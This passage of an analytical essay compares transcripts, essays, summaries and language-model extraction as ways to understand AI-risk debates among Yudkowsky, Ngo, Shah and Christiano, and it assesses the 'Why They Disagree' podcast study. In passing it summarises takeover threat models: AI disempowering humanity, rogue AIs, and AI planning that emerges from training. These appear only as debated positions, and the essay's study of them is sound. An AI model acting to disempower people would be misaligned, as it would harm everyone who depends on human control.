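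Ngo had corrections too. He was talking about any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including a general one that only answers questions, and not just about narrow AI. Shah had also written that, in Ngo's view, narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo rejected this because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI for things that could destroy the world.

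The live chat contains the best arguments about the claim. Yudkowsky said that if help with literature reviews were enough to save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on it. Shah didn't find that crazy, but agreed that it wasn't the main point. However, a transcript can leave a lot open, and the chat includes a remark that an editor preparing an essay would have asked Shah to clarify. His draft had called the claim about alignment research "a major crux". After they had separated its three meanings, he wrote that it was revealing that "this is not in fact the crux of disagreement". "This" could mean the ambiguity, which fits the previous sentence better and would leave his view of the crux unchanged, or the claim itself, which would mean he had stopped considering it a major crux within a day.

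Shah's draft had one clear advantage over the logs, because he explained in a single sentence why he and Yudkowsky might disagree about whether the same system was safe. Shah expected AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to real planning, while he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change between the two. Shah was an expert who had read the conversation closely, but he still needed both participants to tell him where he had gone wrong before he published a revised summary, and most people who summarise a transcript don't get that help.

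When a reader asked for a summary of the whole series, Bensinger, who had edited it, said he didn't plan to write one beyond the short notes in MIRI's index. He hoped others would, but he preferred deep, partial summaries to shallow, complete ones. He also wanted writers to give their own view, including their objections and which points had changed their minds and how much, rather than be as impersonal as possible. Such summaries avoid some of the difficulty Shah had, because a writer's account of what they took from the dialogue keeps some value even if they misread it. They are less useful to someone who wants to know what Ngo thinks, who would have to read several and guess at each writer's bias.

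An outsider can also add background for newcomers. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander, who had not taken part in the argument about takeoff, traced it back to Hanson.

### The essays of June 2022

Yudkowsky published his standalone essay *AGI Ruin* on 5 June 2022, and Christiano published his own, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, two weeks later.

Neither essay is as well organised as the case for essays would suggest. Yudkowsky began *AGI Ruin* by admitting that he had failed several times to write a well-organised list of reasons why AI will kill people. He explained that readers have different ideas about why humanity might survive, and some are loudly upset if he doesn't address theirs first. He published "a poorly organized list of individual rants" instead, because the alternative was to publish nothing. Christiano introduced *Where I agree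 and disagree with Eliezer* as partly a response, "written in the same rambling style" and not exhaustive.

Yudkowsky's explanation identifies a real weakness of essays, which have to present the same points in the same order to everyone. Olah and Carter suggest a less flattering explanation, that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could. Both may be true. But a writer can group objections and tell readers where to find their own, so readers' different starting points don't fully explain why the list was so disorganised.

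An essay, like a transcript, may need a separate introduction or summary. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky told readers who didn't know what instrumental convergence was that they needed a different introduction, which would have turned away most of the AI experts in Field's survey. Someone then wrote *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* because the original was longer and less organised than they wanted.

Christiano's essay was much closer to what Bensinger had asked for, since it was partial and organised around the writer's own view. It started with a numbered list of points on which he agreed with Yudkowsky. The first three were that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that dangerous systems could exist soon without a strong consensus that they are dangerous, and that even with a consensus there was a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive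 way. One reader concluded that the two agreed about more than the reader had thought.

That third point is a good test of the formats because Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued about it in 2021. Yudkowsky expected governments to handle AI badly and compared the situation to Covid and the subprime mortgage crisis, while Ngo thought he was picking the worst examples. MIRI's index includes one line on Yudkowsky's prediction that governments won't prepare or coordinate competently, and omits Ngo's objection. Readers of Christiano's list can quickly learn that one of Yudkowsky's main opponents shares much of his pessimism about governments. They would take longer to find the point in the log, but the log also includes Ngo's objection.

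Standalone essays compete for attention, and the more accurate one may not get more of it, whereas a transcript at least presents both sides together. One person who recommended Christiano's essay thought it lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's. They were glad that Yudkowsky's had drawn attention to the subject, but a bit sad that the more attention-grabbing essay didn't seem to be the more accurate one.

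The longest statement of one side is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025. A book gave them room to explain background that the participants in the logs assumed. But an opponent can't interrupt a book to ask what a sentence means, as Shah did with the nanomachines.

### Using language models to read transcripts

If software could extract the arguments from a transcript, readers might have the advantages of both formats. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried this on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews typically last two or three hours. Guests have included Yudkowsky, LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen. The first version of the study covered 463 episodes, and the researchers published an extended and revised version in 2026.

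They used three language models. One divided each interview into topics, and two others separately summarised what the guest had said about AI's risks and effects. The first model then checked both summaries against the transcript and combined them. Next, the two others broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the argument needed, and the first model again chose or combined the results. The models labelled each premise as one of five types:

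- a fact about the present or past
- a forecast
- a claim about cause and effect
- a value judgement
- a definition

The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and classified each pair by whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, they labeled 7,526 of 9,182 pairs as conflicting. For each of these, they searched for the premises that clashed and marked a clash as a "root" if it didn't depend on any of the others.

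Truong and colleagues concluded that the dispute over existential risk is mainly about cause and effect, particularly design and emergence, and found little disagreement about values. Optimists think engineers can design an AI's behaviour, while pessimists expect advanced systems to develop properties that their designers can't anticipate. This fits much of what Shah and Yudkowsky argued about, since Yudkowsky expected planning to emerge from training whether or not developers wanted it.

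Their comparison of LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, shows what the method can do. The models found seven clashes and reduced them to three roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up
- whether good AIs could stop rogue ones
- whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a risk that allows no second chance

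This is far easier to use than two long interviews. Truong and colleagues call the roots "three specific, researchable questions", but that is too hopeful, because Christiano and Yudkowsky spent days on a version of the first without finding a good test, and nobody can safely test the third. The roots are also not cruxes in Sabien's sense. Truong and colleagues used a model to judge which clashes would disappear if the two men settled a root, but nobody asked LeCun whether settling it would change his mind about extinction. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study often failed to predict whether settling a question would change their own minds.

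### How far to trust the extractions

Two doctoral students checked the results by working through 30 summaries by hand and comparing their versions with the models'. In the November 2025 output, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 chains of reasoning, and the students had found arguments that the models missed. After the researchers revised the system, both students fully accepted 196 of 200 chains from the same summaries.

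That is a big improvement, but the check has gaps. The students worked from the summaries, not the interviews, so they would not have noticed if a model had already distorted a guest's view. They also knew they were reviewing a new version. The number of chains from the same 30 summaries nearly doubled, which suggests that what counts as a separate argument depends partly on the system.

The printed examples raise a similar doubt about how the models labelled the types of premise. In the first version, the models extracted from LeCun's interview the premise that people can control AI's behaviour through design. They labelled it a fact, although it is one side of the disagreement that Truong and colleagues describe as causal. The main finding depends on these labels, which may still be right on average.

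More fundamentally, the five types have no place for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that such disagreements may need their own analysis. Andreessen, for example, dismissed arguments for existential risk partly because they make no testable predictions, and the models recorded this as a set of facts, definitions and value judgements. Hanson and Yudkowsky, Ngo and Yudkowsky, and the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study all ended up disagreeing about standards of evidence. A tool that can't represent such disagreements might list causal questions without showing why answering them wouldn't settle the dispute.

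Such tools weaken the complaint that every reader has to repeat the same work, since a model can reorder an argument, drop the dead ends and suggest the missing premises. They don't prevent the kind of mistake Shah made when he reported Yudkowsky's own word and still misrepresented him, which only Yudkowsky could point out. A model given the same notes could easily make the same mistake, and would repeat it thousands of times across a large set of interviews. It is safer to treat the extracted premises as an index with links to their source passages, so that readers can check the ones they care about, but this requires a published transcript.

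### What a fair comparison would need

The evidence for either format is mostly individual complaints. The wiki reader disliked two of the MIRI texts, and someone else found "AGI Ruin" too disorganised, but neither could test whether they would have learned more from the same argument in another format.

Researchers could test this by choosing a dispute and randomly giving people the transcript, an essay from each side, a summary that both participants had corrected, or a list of premises extracted by a model. Everyone should get the same amount of time, perhaps two hours, because a format that works only for people with 13 hours to spare is of little use to most readers. They would then do three tasks:

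1. Explain each side's position. The original participants would grade the answers without knowing which text each person had read, much as Soares once judged Shah's account of MIRI's view.
2. Predict how each participant would answer a question that none of the texts discusses.
3. Identify a concession, an error or an unanswered question in the exchange.

Essay readers would probably do better on the first task and transcript readers on the third. The second is harder to predict, and it matters most to someone who wants to apply the argument to a new AI system. The researchers would have to measure changes of opinion separately, since a persuasive essay could win readers over without helping them understand the other side. They would also need to use several disputes and several writers, because otherwise the results might only reflect the skill of one essayist or one group, and to count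 everyone who gave up partway through.
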